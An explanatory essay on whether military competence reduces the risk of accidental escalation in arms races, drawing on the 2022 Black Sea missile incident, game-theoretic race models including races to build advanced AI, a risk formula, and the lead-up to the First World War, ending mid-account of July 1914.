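# Arms races and accidental escalation: does military competence lower the risk?

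## What the claim means: arms races, accidents and competence

An arms race is a competition in which rivals build up or improve weapons in response to each other, faster than they otherwise would. It costs money, and it may tempt one side to attack while it is ahead. It also creates a risk of accidental escalation, in which a false alarm, a stray missile or a pilot who mishears an order starts fighting that neither side wants and that governments then fail to stop. On one view, this risk comes mainly from incompetent armed forces, because competent ones make fewer mistakes and catch more of them. On the opposing view, competent armed forces take on more work, and more dangerous work, so their skill reduces the risk less than it seems to, or not at all.

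An encounter over the Black Sea on 29 September 2022 illustrates most of what the two sides disagree about. An unarmed British surveillance aircraft, an RC-135W Rivet Joint, was flying a pre-declared route in international airspace near Crimea. Two armed Russian Su-27 fighters stayed near it for about ninety minutes, and one of them released a missile. Russia blamed a technical malfunction, and Britain publicly accepted this explanation. Two American officials later told the New York Times that the pilot had misunderstood a radar operator on the ground, thought he had permission to fire, and fired a missile that did not launch properly, according to Bowen's *Russian harassment of NATO aircraft and escalation risk* (2023). The BBC's *Rogue Russian pilot tried to shoot down RAF aircraft in 2022* (2023) reports, citing three Western defence sources, that the pilot fired two missiles and that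 the first missed rather than malfunctioned. City AM's *Russia admits error after pilot ‘thought he had permission to shoot down RAF spy plane’* (2023) reports that the ground station's words were something like "you have the target", which one pilot took as permission to fire. The other pilot did not, and swore at him.

These accounts rest on unnamed officials and disagree about the missile, but they agree that an order was misread. Military skill did not always make the encounter safer. The British crew kept to its route and could listen to the Russians' radio traffic, but that ability is also why an aircraft with room for thirty people was within range of a fighter. The second Russian pilot understood the order, while the first had no trouble locking on to his target. The crew survived because the weapon failed or missed, and a better one might have killed them. Britain was careful to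 suspend the patrols, wait for Moscow's answer and tell the Russians about the fighter escort before resuming flights, but the escort also brought armed aircraft from two nuclear powers into the same airspace.

### Arms races and the security dilemma

Scholars disagree about how fast weapons must accumulate before a competition counts as an arms race, and some set no threshold. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) starts from the definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace gave in 1979. Wallace reserved the term for nations whose military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry, not for domestic reasons. He considered growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation normal, and growth of more than 10 per cent, sometimes 20 or 25, a sign of a race. The usual examples are the naval competition between Britain and Germany before the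 First World War and the nuclear competition between the United States and the Soviet Union.

Military budgets, however, are a poor guide to the risk of accidents. That risk depends on how many weapons are ready to use, how close they come to the rival's, and how much time people have to think. A state can worsen all three without spending much more, so the looser definition of an arms race suits this question better than Wallace's.

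Rivals may enter an arms race even if none of them plans an attack. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) gave the classic explanation, which is that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that large could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained that a superior German navy would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct, because the German fleet was directed against Britain, but the Germans knew that the British fleet could cut off their own trade and colonies.

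Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, credits Jervis with explaining how states with compatible goals still end up in competition and at war. Scharre notes that Glaser also saw a gap in the definition of the security dilemma, because it is not obvious why a rival's loss of security is bad when it may deter the rival. The harm comes if the rival arms in response and leaves the first state no safer than before, or less safe. Theorists have built formal models to explain why rivals keep accepting a danger that they share and can see.

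### How a conflict widens

Escalation means that a confrontation or war grows more intense or spreads. *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller, Medeiros and colleagues, 2008), a RAND Corporation study with recommendations for the US Air Force, sorts escalation by mechanism into deliberate, inadvertent and accidental. The accidental category includes acts by forces that disobey or misunderstand their leaders. Because a better fuse will not prevent such unauthorised acts, they need a separate example.

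Escalation between two countries whose navies share a strait can be deliberate, inadvertent, accidental or unauthorised. It is deliberate if one government orders its ships to sink the other's patrol boat, knowing that the other will probably hit back but thinking the gain worth it. It is inadvertent if the government orders something whose effect it does not foresee. For example, it might jam the other country's coastal radars so that a convoy can pass, unaware that the same radars watch for incoming missiles, and the other country, no longer able to detect an attack, opens fire. Escalation is accidental if a technician testing a launcher fires a live missile into the patrol boat by mistake. It is unauthorised if a captain with orders to hold fire sinks the boat anyway, because he has lost his temper or believes that his government has become too afraid to act.

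Morgan and colleagues give historical examples. In the First World War, Germany deliberately turned to unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to strangle the British war economy. In 1950 the United States did not see that China would probably intervene in Korea if United Nations forces kept advancing north. China had signalled its intention too subtly and did not realise that Washington had missed the signal. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities systematically.

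Only the first step in the London case was an accident. People chose the later steps, which is one reason some scholars doubt that accidental wars happen.

The remedy depends on the type of escalation. Threats can deter deliberate escalation, but they are useless against inadvertent escalation, because the state that causes it does not realize it is escalating. That state needs to learn what its rival will not tolerate. To prevent accidents, Morgan and colleagues recommend reliable design, training, clear rules about when to fire, and firm command. They warn that steps to deter a deliberate attack may make accidents more likely.

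The Black Sea shot falls somewhere between an accident and an unauthorised act. The pilot meant to fire, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that Moscow meant him to. Since no war followed, it was also a near miss, an event that could have led to disaster but did not.

### Four kinds of competence

Competence is the ability to do what one intends. In armed forces it has at least four parts. Technical reliability means that equipment works as intended, so that a launcher fires when commanded and only then. Operational skill is the ability of crews and units to do things like track a submarine or fly close to another aircraft at night without hitting it. Judgement in a crisis means reading an ambiguous event correctly and foreseeing how the rival will read one's response. Political restraint means that leaders weigh whether a mission is worth its danger and can leave a provocation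 unanswered.

A force may have any of these without the others, and reliability and skill vary even between the services of one country. Scharre singles out the American submarine service, whose rigorous procedures have given it an extremely low accident rate. In the US armed forces as a whole, accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 people between 2006 and 2020. Scharre calls this business as usual, because armed forces expect high performance in dangerous work but do not expect to avoid every accident.

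A military can be skilled at operations and still judge their effects poorly. Morgan and colleagues found that Chinese and American doctrine both prized surprise, speed and deep strikes, and that neither appeared to consider how an adversary might react in a limited war. Fourteen years later, a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2022), a Washington research institute, observed that commanders already weigh the risk to their forces, mission and strategy, and argued that they still needed to add the risk that the enemy would respond with more force or on a wider front.

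Restraint is also different from readiness. In June 2019 an Iranian missile brought down an American surveillance drone, and Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike on Iranian radar and missile sites, by his own account ten minutes before it was due. His forces were ready, but their readiness played no part in his decision to hold them back. Bowen asks, however, whether the lack of an armed response gave adversaries more freedom to attack drones.

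If competence includes restraint, the claim is almost true by definition, because a state that never takes needless risks or overreacts will stumble into few wars. In the version worth debating, competence means reliability and operational skill, which states can improve with money and training and which an arms race rewards.

### The optimistic argument and the reply

The case for competence has three premises and a conclusion:

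1. Every government in the competition wants its country to survive, so none of them wants a war that could destroy it.
2. If such a war comes all the same, it comes through error: a machine fails, or someone misreads a signal or ignores an order.
3. Competent forces make fewer errors, and catch more of the errors that they make.
4. Competence therefore lowers the risk of such a war.

There are good reasons to think that competence reduces accidents. If two independent checks each miss one error in ten, together they miss only one in a hundred. Armed forces have their own reasons to build in such checks because, as Scharre points out, they want to be able to trust their weapons and control their own units. Practice also seems to help. The Soviet and Russian submarine service has had a much higher accident rate than the American one, and Morgan and colleagues judge that new nuclear states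 are more likely than established ones to make catastrophic errors, because they lack doctrine and experience in handling the weapons.

A pessimist can accept all of this about any single patrol or alert and still reject the conclusion, because skill changes what states attempt. A navy that can keep thirty ships at sea will tend to send out thirty. A pilot who can fly safely within fifty metres of a rival will get orders to do it, and a headquarters that can answer a warning in five minutes will write plans that depend on that speed. So exposure, the number of occasions for an accident, grows with ability. This is a state-level form of risk compensation, the habit of taking greater risks because an activity has become safer.

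Rivals also react, a point CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) makes to American planners. Technological superiority may help deter attacks, but deterrence does not reduce accidents. New weapons soon spread to states with lower safety standards and smaller safety budgets, and the interactions among all countries' systems become more numerous and complex. On this reasoning, progress towards superiority will probably raise the risk of losing control.

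Military success can itself cause escalation. Morgan and colleagues recall a prediction that the political scientist Barry Posen made in the 1980s about a conventional war in Europe. He expected NATO to suppress Soviet air-defence radars and attack Soviet missile submarines in the Arctic. The better NATO did both, the more reason Soviet leaders would have had to fear a nuclear first strike and to use their own nuclear weapons while they still could. This escalation would not have required a technical mistake, so drill and good engineering would not have prevented it.

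Pessimists also say that racing makes systems less reliable, but the evidence for this is less direct than it looks. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft. Under schedule pressure, its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, and in April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people. But the programme manager spoke of a funding deadline, not of a rival's aircraft, so while the case is good evidence that haste reduces testing, it is weak evidence that rivalry causes the haste. Some sociologists go further and hold that complex, tightly linked systems will have accidents however good their operators are.

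### A formula for comparing cases

Much of the disagreement is about different quantities, and a simple product keeps them apart:

expected accidental wars per year = N × p × m × r

N is the number of occasions in a year on which an accident could happen, such as flights with weapons, alerts, warnings and close encounters. p is the chance that one of them goes wrong, m is the chance that nobody catches the error in time, and r is the chance that the response to an uncaught error leads to war. Reliability and operational skill act mostly on p and m, judgement on m and r, and restraint on N and r. "Expected" means a long-run average, so a value of 0.001 means one such war in a thousand years, if nothing else changed.

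In an invented example, if there are 1,000 occasions a year (N) and the chance at each of the three steps (p, m and r) is 1 in 100, the result is 0.001 a year. If skill then cuts p × m tenfold, but racing raises N tenfold and also raises r threefold because the rivals trust each other less and have less time, the result triples to 0.003.

| Invented case | N | p × m | r | Wars per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
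| Starting point | 1,000 | 1/10,000 | 1/100 | 0.001 |
| More skill, no race | 1,000 | 1/100,000 | 1/100 | 0.0001 |
| Race, no more skill | 10,000 | 1/10,000 | 3/100 | 0.03 |
| Race and more skill | 10,000 | 1/100,000 | 3/100 | 0.003 |

Skilled racers run three times the risk that they ran before the race began. At a constant rate over fifty years, this raises the chance of at least one war from about 5 per cent to about 14 per cent. They also run a tenth of the risk of unskilled racers, which supports a more optimistic reading of the same table. The right comparison depends on whether the race would have happened without the skill. If it would, skill only lowers the risk. But if skill made the extra patrols possible and attractive, the risk from those patrols is partly an effect of skill, and with these numbers skill would have to cut p × m thirtyfold to keep the risk at its pre-race level.

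The method comes from engineering. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the Stanford engineer Hellman explains it through the Concorde crash of July 2000. A tyre burst on debris and ruptured a fuel tank, and the leaking fuel caught fire and brought the aircraft down. No Concorde had crashed before, but its tyres had been failing at ten to a hundred times the rate of the subsonic fleet, and more than one failure in ten had pierced a tank. Near misses similarly provide data on the early steps of a sequence that has never been completed.

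Hellman's 2012 course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, breaks down one route to nuclear war, a crisis over Cuba, in much this way. He counted three events in fifty years that could have set off such a crisis, or 6 per cent a year. One of the three did, which gives 2 per cent a year. He put the chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50 per cent, which makes the chance of nuclear use 0.2 to 1 per cent a year, with a further step before full-scale war. The crisis rate is based on a count of very few events, and the chance of a crisis leading to nuclear use is based on opinion. The participants' views that Hellman collected supported anything from 1 to 50 per cent, and he discounted the low end because the men who held those views had not known, or had not weighed, how many Soviet nuclear weapons were within reach of the fighting.

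The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) warns in general terms that such analyses can contain large uncertainties and depend on their assumptions. The four factors are therefore better for sorting cases than for measuring them. They exclude deliberate war, and they cover inadvertent escalation only if a misread operation counts as an occasion that went wrong.

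Multiplying the four averages gives a reliable result only if the factors are independent, and they probably are not. In a crisis more aircraft fly, crews tire, officers have less time to check a warning, and leaders expect the worst. For example, the 1,000 occasions in the starting numbers might include 900 in calm weeks, when an uncaught error never leads to war, and 100 in a crisis, when one in ten does. The average r is still 1 in 100. If errors slip through 0.5 per cent of the time in calm weeks and 5.5 per cent of the time in the crisis, the average m is also still 1 in 100. The expected number of wars is now 0.0055 a year, more than five times the original figure, although all four averages are unchanged. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis, 0.13 per cent of a sixty-six-year period, likely accounted for more than a tenth of that period's total risk of nuclear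 war.

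## Why rivals who want to survive still take shared risks

The four-factor formula takes the number of occasions and the odds at each step as given, but governments choose much of both. A government that fears disaster above everything may still not choose fewer patrols and slower, safer weapons, even though it presumably could. Race models, a branch of game theory, explain why. A state that ranks disaster last may still accept some chance of it to improve its chance of winning. Suppose a state values winning a competition at 1, losing it at 0.5 and a disaster that ruins everyone at 0. A gamble with an 80 per cent chance of winning and a 20 per cent chance of disaster is worth 0.8, so the state prefers it to a safe defeat. Its rival reasons the same way, and together they can end up with a risk that leaves both worse off than if neither had gambled.

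The models describe races to be first with a powerful technology, such as an atomic bomb or advanced AI. They need some adapting to apply to ships in a contested strait, but they show which kinds of skill would make a rivalry safer and which would not.

### Capability minus safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) present the simplest model in *Racing to the Precipice*. It describes teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, but they note that it also fits other technology races. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions lower its score. This is the safety-performance tradeoff, the choice between fielding a more capable version of a technology and a safer one. The team with the highest score wins, and its technology then works with probability s and causes a disaster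 with probability 1 − s.

Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here e stands for enmity: at e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, and four steps give the amount:

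1. If the leader wins with safety s, the laggard expects s(1 − e).
2. To win instead, the laggard must make up the gap by cutting precautions, so its own safety has to be just below s − Δ. Winning on those terms is worth almost s − Δ to it.
3. The laggard therefore leaves the leader alone if s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.
4. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader chooses s = min(1, Δ/e).

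Armstrong and colleagues state the same result: the top team's safety is Δ/e where that is below 1, and 1 otherwise.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. The laggard's safety is 0.2, which brings its score level with the leader's, and the leader wins narrowly. Neither can do better by changing its safety alone. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, it would lose to the laggard and its expected utility would fall from 0.4 to 0.1. If the laggard cut its safety further, it would win, but its technology would be so dangerous that it would expect less than the 0.2 it gets by losing. If both took every precaution, the leader would still win, there would be no risk, and their utilities would be 1 and 0.5 instead of 0.4 and 0.2. But the laggard could then win by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, which is worth more to it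 than 0.5. The leader would respond with a small cut of its own, and the cuts would continue until safety was back at 0.4 and 0.2.

With a lead of 0.5 and the same enmity, the leader can maintain complete safety and still win, so the risk is zero. The laggard could win only by reducing its safety below 0.5, and winning that way is worth less to it than the 0.5 it gets from a safe defeat.

In this model, greater competence lowers the risk only if it widens the gap between the rivals. If both sides gain 0.3 in capability, the lead is still 0.2 and the risk is still 60 per cent. If only the leader gains 0.1, the risk falls to 40 per cent, but if only the laggard gains 0.1, the risk to everyone rises to 80 per cent. Doubling both capabilities lowers the risk to 20 per cent because it also doubles the lead.

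Armstrong and colleagues also average over many possible races by drawing each team's capability at random from a range. With enmity at 1 and a range from 0 to 1, their formula gives an average risk of 67 per cent for two teams that know each other's capabilities and 83 per cent for five. With a range from 0 to 2, skill matters more to the result than cutting corners does, and the risk for two teams falls to 42 per cent. This gives optimists some comfort, because teams have little temptation to gamble when a technology rewards skill far more than cutting corners.

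### When a safer technology makes the race more dangerous

The teams in Armstrong's model choose once and never learn, whereas *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can learn as they go and wait if they like. The November 2022 version is labelled a preliminary draft, and no journal version seems to have followed.

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up each round. It can wait, implement the technology fully or implement it partially. Full implementation means using the most capable version its knowledge allows. Partial implementation means using a version one step weaker, which it understands better and which is less likely to cause a disaster. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology, and the danger is gone. The payoffs are 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster, with e below 1, so again both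 states rank disaster last.

In this setting, better engineering can backfire. If a powerful version becomes somewhat safer, states that had avoided it may start to use it, which is risk compensation. Stafford and colleagues compute an example with enmity of 0.3 in which one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1. A partial version has a 5 per cent chance of disaster each time a state uses it, and the authors vary the danger of a full version. The states' behaviour shifts at about 17 per cent and again at about 20 per cent. Where the model allows several stable patterns, the authors report the safest. Running three values through the model's rules, with the paper's other settings, gives the following results:

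| Danger of a full version, per use | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | Both use full versions at once | 17% |
| 18% | The leader uses a partial version and the laggard waits; both use full versions if the laggard catches up | 9% |
| 22% | Both wait; both use partial versions if the laggard catches up | 4% |

In the bottom row, each state has a one in four chance of moving up a level each round. The laggard catches up before the leader masters the technology in three cases out of seven. The tied race that follows ends in disaster about 9 per cent of the time, so the overall chance of disaster is about 4 per cent. In the top row, the leader uses its best version immediately, and the race nearly always ends in the first round, either because the leader wins or because disaster strikes.

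Cutting the danger of the full version from 22 to 16 per cent would therefore quadruple the total risk. Even a cut to 6 per cent would leave the total at about 6 per cent, still above where it began. Once both states use full versions anyway, every further improvement lowers the risk, and states with high enmity reach that point sooner. So safety engineering helps most reliably between bitter enemies, who would have used the full version regardless, and is most likely to raise the risk between rivals who would otherwise have avoided it out of caution. The jumps in risk are sudden partly because each state in the model has only a few versions to choose from and cannot become slightly more reckless.

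The two models give different results for close races. In Armstrong's, a tie is the most dangerous case, because neither side takes any safety precautions. Stafford and colleagues find that a tie can be safer than a race with a leader and a laggard, provided that enmity is high and the laggard's basic version of the technology works fairly well. Such a laggard has a real chance of winning, but only by using technology it barely understands. If it catches up, it can use the same basic version at lower risk. In one of their illustrations, that risk falls from 11 to 1 per cent.

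If enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard prefers to wait, and the race becomes more dangerous when the laggard catches up. The paper compares the states to runners. Runners who are neck and neck have little reason to cheat, and those far behind give up, but one who is just too far behind to win honestly may cut a corner.

The models reach different conclusions because they define improvement differently. In Armstrong's model, greater capability only makes the laggard faster, while in Stafford's, greater knowledge also makes any given weapon safer to use, and the laggard has time to wait for that knowledge. Stafford's definition is closer to what people usually mean by a competent armed force. It gives a more hopeful answer, but only for a laggard so desperate that it would otherwise have gambled.

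### Knowing how far ahead the rival is

In Armstrong's model the slightest advantage decides the race. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add it. With k for capability minus safety, the chance that state i beats state j is

exp(m × kᵢ) / [exp(m × kᵢ) + exp(m × kⱼ)]

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A state that is ahead by 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 62 per cent if m is 5, 73 per cent if m is 10 and 99 per cent if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model turns into Armstrong's. The leader's safety approaches min(1, Δ/e) and the laggard's approaches 1 − e times that, which gives the 0.4 and 0.2 of the example above.

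Arms races are usually more dangerous when the outcome depends less on luck, because each precaution a state drops then raises its chance of winning by more. When luck dominates, a state gains little by dropping precautions, so it stays careful.

Good intelligence about a rival, which most people would count as a military skill, can raise or lower the risk. If a state learns that the two are far apart in capability, both can relax. If it learns that they are close, both cut precautions to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the calming effect is stronger when decisiveness (m) is low and the alarming effect when it is high. In their main example, where enmity is 0.9, the change comes at m = 6. States that do not know even their own capability are never more reckless than states that know only their own. For two teams with enmity at 1 and capabilities ranging up to 2, Armstrong's formulas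 give a risk of zero if neither team knows any capability, 33 per cent if each knows its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of ignorance. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States hurried to catch up. By the time it learned the true numbers, in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They cite Sputnik as an example of the danger of knowing too much. Its launch in October 1957 showed the US government how close the competition was and pushed it to speed up a satellite programme it had neglected.

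These cases illustrate the logic but do not test it. They were chosen to fit it, and the number of missiles is weak evidence of how many precautions anyone dropped. According to a footnote in the paper, the space race probably carried less risk than many other races.

So far, only the winner's technology could cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a case closer to accidental escalation, in which the loser's carelessness can cause one too, as it would if either side's fighter could release the stray missile. Each state's precautions then protect it less, since its rival may ruin both anyway. In most cases, both states take fewer precautions and the total risk rises.

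### An experiment with rival companies

Direct evidence on how people behave in such races is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han reported on an online game in which pairs of participants played competing companies. Each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately, with 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units.

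The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The researchers recruited 471 people, and their main analysis covers 338 of them and 2,888 decisions.

Both of the main predictions that the researchers had registered in advance failed. People played Unsafe about as often when the maximum was 90 per cent as when it was 60, and those with more taste for gambling did not play Unsafe more. The group with a 10 per cent maximum, which the researchers added later, did play Unsafe more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the test statistics and regressions agree on this one.)

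The maximum risk may have mattered so little because a player can beat an always-Safe rival in a nine-round game with a single Unsafe round, which carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback even in the 90 per cent group. That player expects about 99 units, while two players who always play Safe get 59 each.

The positive findings come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned. After a rival played Unsafe, the odds that a player would do so in the next round roughly doubled. The evidence for an effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. Among players who had just played Safe against a Safe rival, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect is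 small and in the opposite direction.

The experiment also leaves out the risk of a shared disaster, which matters most here, because a setback hurt only the player who caused it. Every participant had a rival, so the results cannot show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition. They do support the idea that recklessness spreads by imitation, which suggests that a careful state with a careless rival may become reckless too.

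### Counting only part of the danger

Rivals in a shared-risk race have two separate reasons to go too fast. They want the prize, and they do not count the harm their speed does to others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) separates the two. In Gan's model, three AI companies decide how much of their computing power to spend on making their systems more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three, and a company that arrives earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize.

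Each company weighs the gain from arriving a month sooner against the extra danger. If all three followed a common rule, they would accept another month of delay whenever it cut the cumulative danger by at least 0.25 percentage points, which is their monthly discount rate. A company acting alone bears only a third of the danger it adds, so its threshold is three times as high, at 0.75 points. The contest for the prize adds another 7.5 points, which brings the threshold to about 8.3.

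In Gan's baseline, the racing companies get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule they would take 69 months, with a 6 per cent chance. The share of that difference due to the contest for the prize depends on which cause Gan removes first. If he removes only the contest, the risk falls to 12 per cent, and the contest seems to account for about nine tenths of the gap. If he first makes each company count all the danger it adds, the risk falls to 33 per cent, which leaves only about four tenths for the contest. The contest and the companies' disregard for some of the danger they add multiply each other's effects, so removing either one greatly reduces the risk.

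None of these figures is a forecast. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the number of companies come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. The split between the two problems is more useful than the figures themselves, because the remedies differ. Sharing out the prize weakens the contest, while a rule that binds everyone deals with both problems. One company's restraint achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly.

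Gan also finds milder risk compensation. A 25 per cent rise in the productivity of safety research would cut the risk from 75 to 63 per cent if the companies kept to their old speed. Instead they go faster and the risk falls only to 66 per cent, which cancels about a quarter of the gain. Gan's companies can adjust their speed by small amounts, while Stafford's states switch from one version of a technology to another. Gan's model is therefore the better guide to patrols, which can increase one flight at a time, and Stafford's is the better guide to putting a new system into service, which is more like a switch.

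### Prizes, known odds and single-minded states

In all of these models the race has a finish line, but most military competition, such as patrolling a strait, does not. Even the race for the atomic bomb gave the United States a monopoly of only four years. When the loser soon catches up, losing does little harm, which in these models means low enmity and more caution. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that even bitter rivals have little reason to cut many corners on the next generation of fighter jets or tanks. On the other hand, rivals in a competition without an end face the same choice repeatedly, and small yearly risks add up. They also get chances to reward each other's restraint, which a single race does not offer.

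The models also assume that states know the odds. Armstrong's teams choose a level of safety and know exactly how much risk it carries. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues concluded that this was very unlikely, but some of them remained uneasy until the Trinity test in July 1945. When nobody knows the true danger, the state that underrates it most will be the most willing to go ahead. A force that estimates its own accident risks well therefore has an advantage that these models leave out.

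The atomic bomb is a weaker example of racing than it seems, because Germany surrendered two months before the Trinity test. Stafford and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues both use the test to show how fear of a German bomb led scientists to accept a terrible risk, though Emery-Xu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the project went on taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become apparent. Fear of Germany may have started the project, but something else kept it going through the last stage, perhaps the war with Japan or the momentum of a huge programme.

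That momentum is hard to describe in a model that treats each state as a single player with one set of preferences. A president, an air force and a programme manager may want different things, and the one who sets the level of safety may not be the one who fears disaster most. Stafford and colleagues themselves give the example of President Eisenhower, who let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons on their own authority if the Soviet Union invaded, so that a breakdown in communications would not paralyse the defence. He knew that someone down the chain of command might do something foolish, and he accepted that risk to get a faster response. The level of safety then also depended on officers he did not supervise.

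Perhaps the strongest objection is that safety and performance often go together. A weapon that explodes in its own magazine can't be used in battle. A LessWrong commenter made a similar point about Armstrong's model, arguing that teams have to be safe in at least some respects to be effective at all. Stafford and colleagues concede that advantage and shared safety can coincide in some respects, but reply that serious conflicts between them are still common enough to study.

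A small change to Armstrong's model shows how much the objection matters. Suppose that only precautions beyond a safety level of 0.7 slow a team down, because a technology below that level performs no better. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, as before, the leader can now maintain safety of 0.9, because the laggard gains nothing by going below 0.7. The risk of disaster falls from 60 per cent to 10 per cent. In a dead heat, it falls from a certainty to 30 per cent. If good engineering provides most safety without slowing a team down, racing can erode only the rest, and the optimists are largely right.

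However, they are right only about the safety a state wants for its own sake. Reliability protects a state's own crews and keeps its weapons working, so a state in an arms race has good reason to invest in it. Other measures protect both sides but can mean giving up a military advantage, such as allowing time to check a warning, keeping a distance from the rival's aircraft and keeping firm control over who may fire. Keeping nuclear missiles on high alert takes reliable equipment and well-drilled crews, yet Stafford and colleagues list it as a choice that gives up shared safety for a better chance of winning.

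## July 1914 and the dispute over accidental war

In the years before 1914, the general staffs of Europe worked hard, and successfully, to shorten the time between an order to prepare for war and the first battle. When war came, Germany alone moved about three million men to its frontiers in some 11,000 trains, with very few problems. Yet this war became the standard example of an accidental war, so it is a good test of how much military skill protects against one.

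### A race to be ready first

The better-known naval rivalry between Britain and Germany was losing momentum by 1914. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, argues that the race on land influenced the outbreak of war more directly. Military spending by the six European great powers rose by about 50 per cent between 1908 and 1913, mainly because of their armies. New kinds of weapon accounted for little of the increase. The armies competed in readiness, meaning how many trained men each could put into the field and how quickly.

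Armies prepared for war in two stages. In mobilisation, reservists left their jobs and reported to depots, bringing each unit up to wartime strength. In concentration, trains then carried the units to the frontier. Staff officers worked on the timetables for years, because a railway line can carry only a limited number of trains a day and a late train delays those behind it.

In 1910 Russia, still recovering from its defeat by Japan five years earlier, reorganised its army so that it could mobilise faster. Stevenson thinks this reform has the best claim to have started the arms race, although Russia's war plan at the time was defensive. Germany passed laws to enlarge its army in 1912 and 1913. France responded by extending conscripts' service from two years to three, and Russia adopted a four-year expansion programme, which its parliament approved on 7 July 1914. A Franco-Russian railway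 agreement of December 1913 was to make Russia's concentration of troops up to 30 per cent faster by 1917–18.

Germany expected to fight France and Russia together. Its General Staff planned to send most of the army west through Belgium and defeat France before the slower Russian army was ready. This could work only if Germany stayed much faster than Russia, so every Russian improvement threatened the plan. Armstrong's race model similarly finds that a laggard raises the danger by catching up. A Russian army could mobilise and then wait behind its own frontier, but the German plan left no pause between mobilising and attacking. The first German incursions would come within hours of the order to mobilise, according to *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia*, a popular history from Mental Floss.

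### From Sarajevo to the invasion of Belgium

The crisis began with a blunder. On 28 June 1914, a bomb missed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, during a visit to Sarajevo. His hosts then changed his route, but apparently nobody told the driver of the leading car, who followed the original one. As the cars reversed, the Archduke's stopped in front of Gavrilo Princip, a nineteen-year-old Bosnian Serb, who shot him and his wife.

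1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914* describes the deliberate choices that followed. On 5 July Kaiser Wilhelm II promised Austria-Hungary Germany's support against Serbia, even if this led to war with Russia. Ministers in Vienna then wrote an ultimatum they meant Serbia to reject. They waited until the French president had left Russia after a state visit, so that the two allies could not plan a response in person. They delivered the ultimatum on 23 July with a 48-hour deadline.

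On 24 and 25 July the Russian government decided to support Serbia even at the risk of war and began secret preparations that would speed up a later mobilisation. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. The same day Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, warned in a memorandum that Germany's position was worsening each day that its likely enemies prepared.

On 29 July Tsar Nicholas II approved general mobilisation, then withdrew the order that evening after a telegram from the Kaiser and substituted a partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary alone. His generals objected because they had no workable plan for a partial mobilisation and feared it would disrupt the trains and reserves needed for a general one. On the afternoon of 30 July he gave way and ordered general mobilisation to begin the next day.

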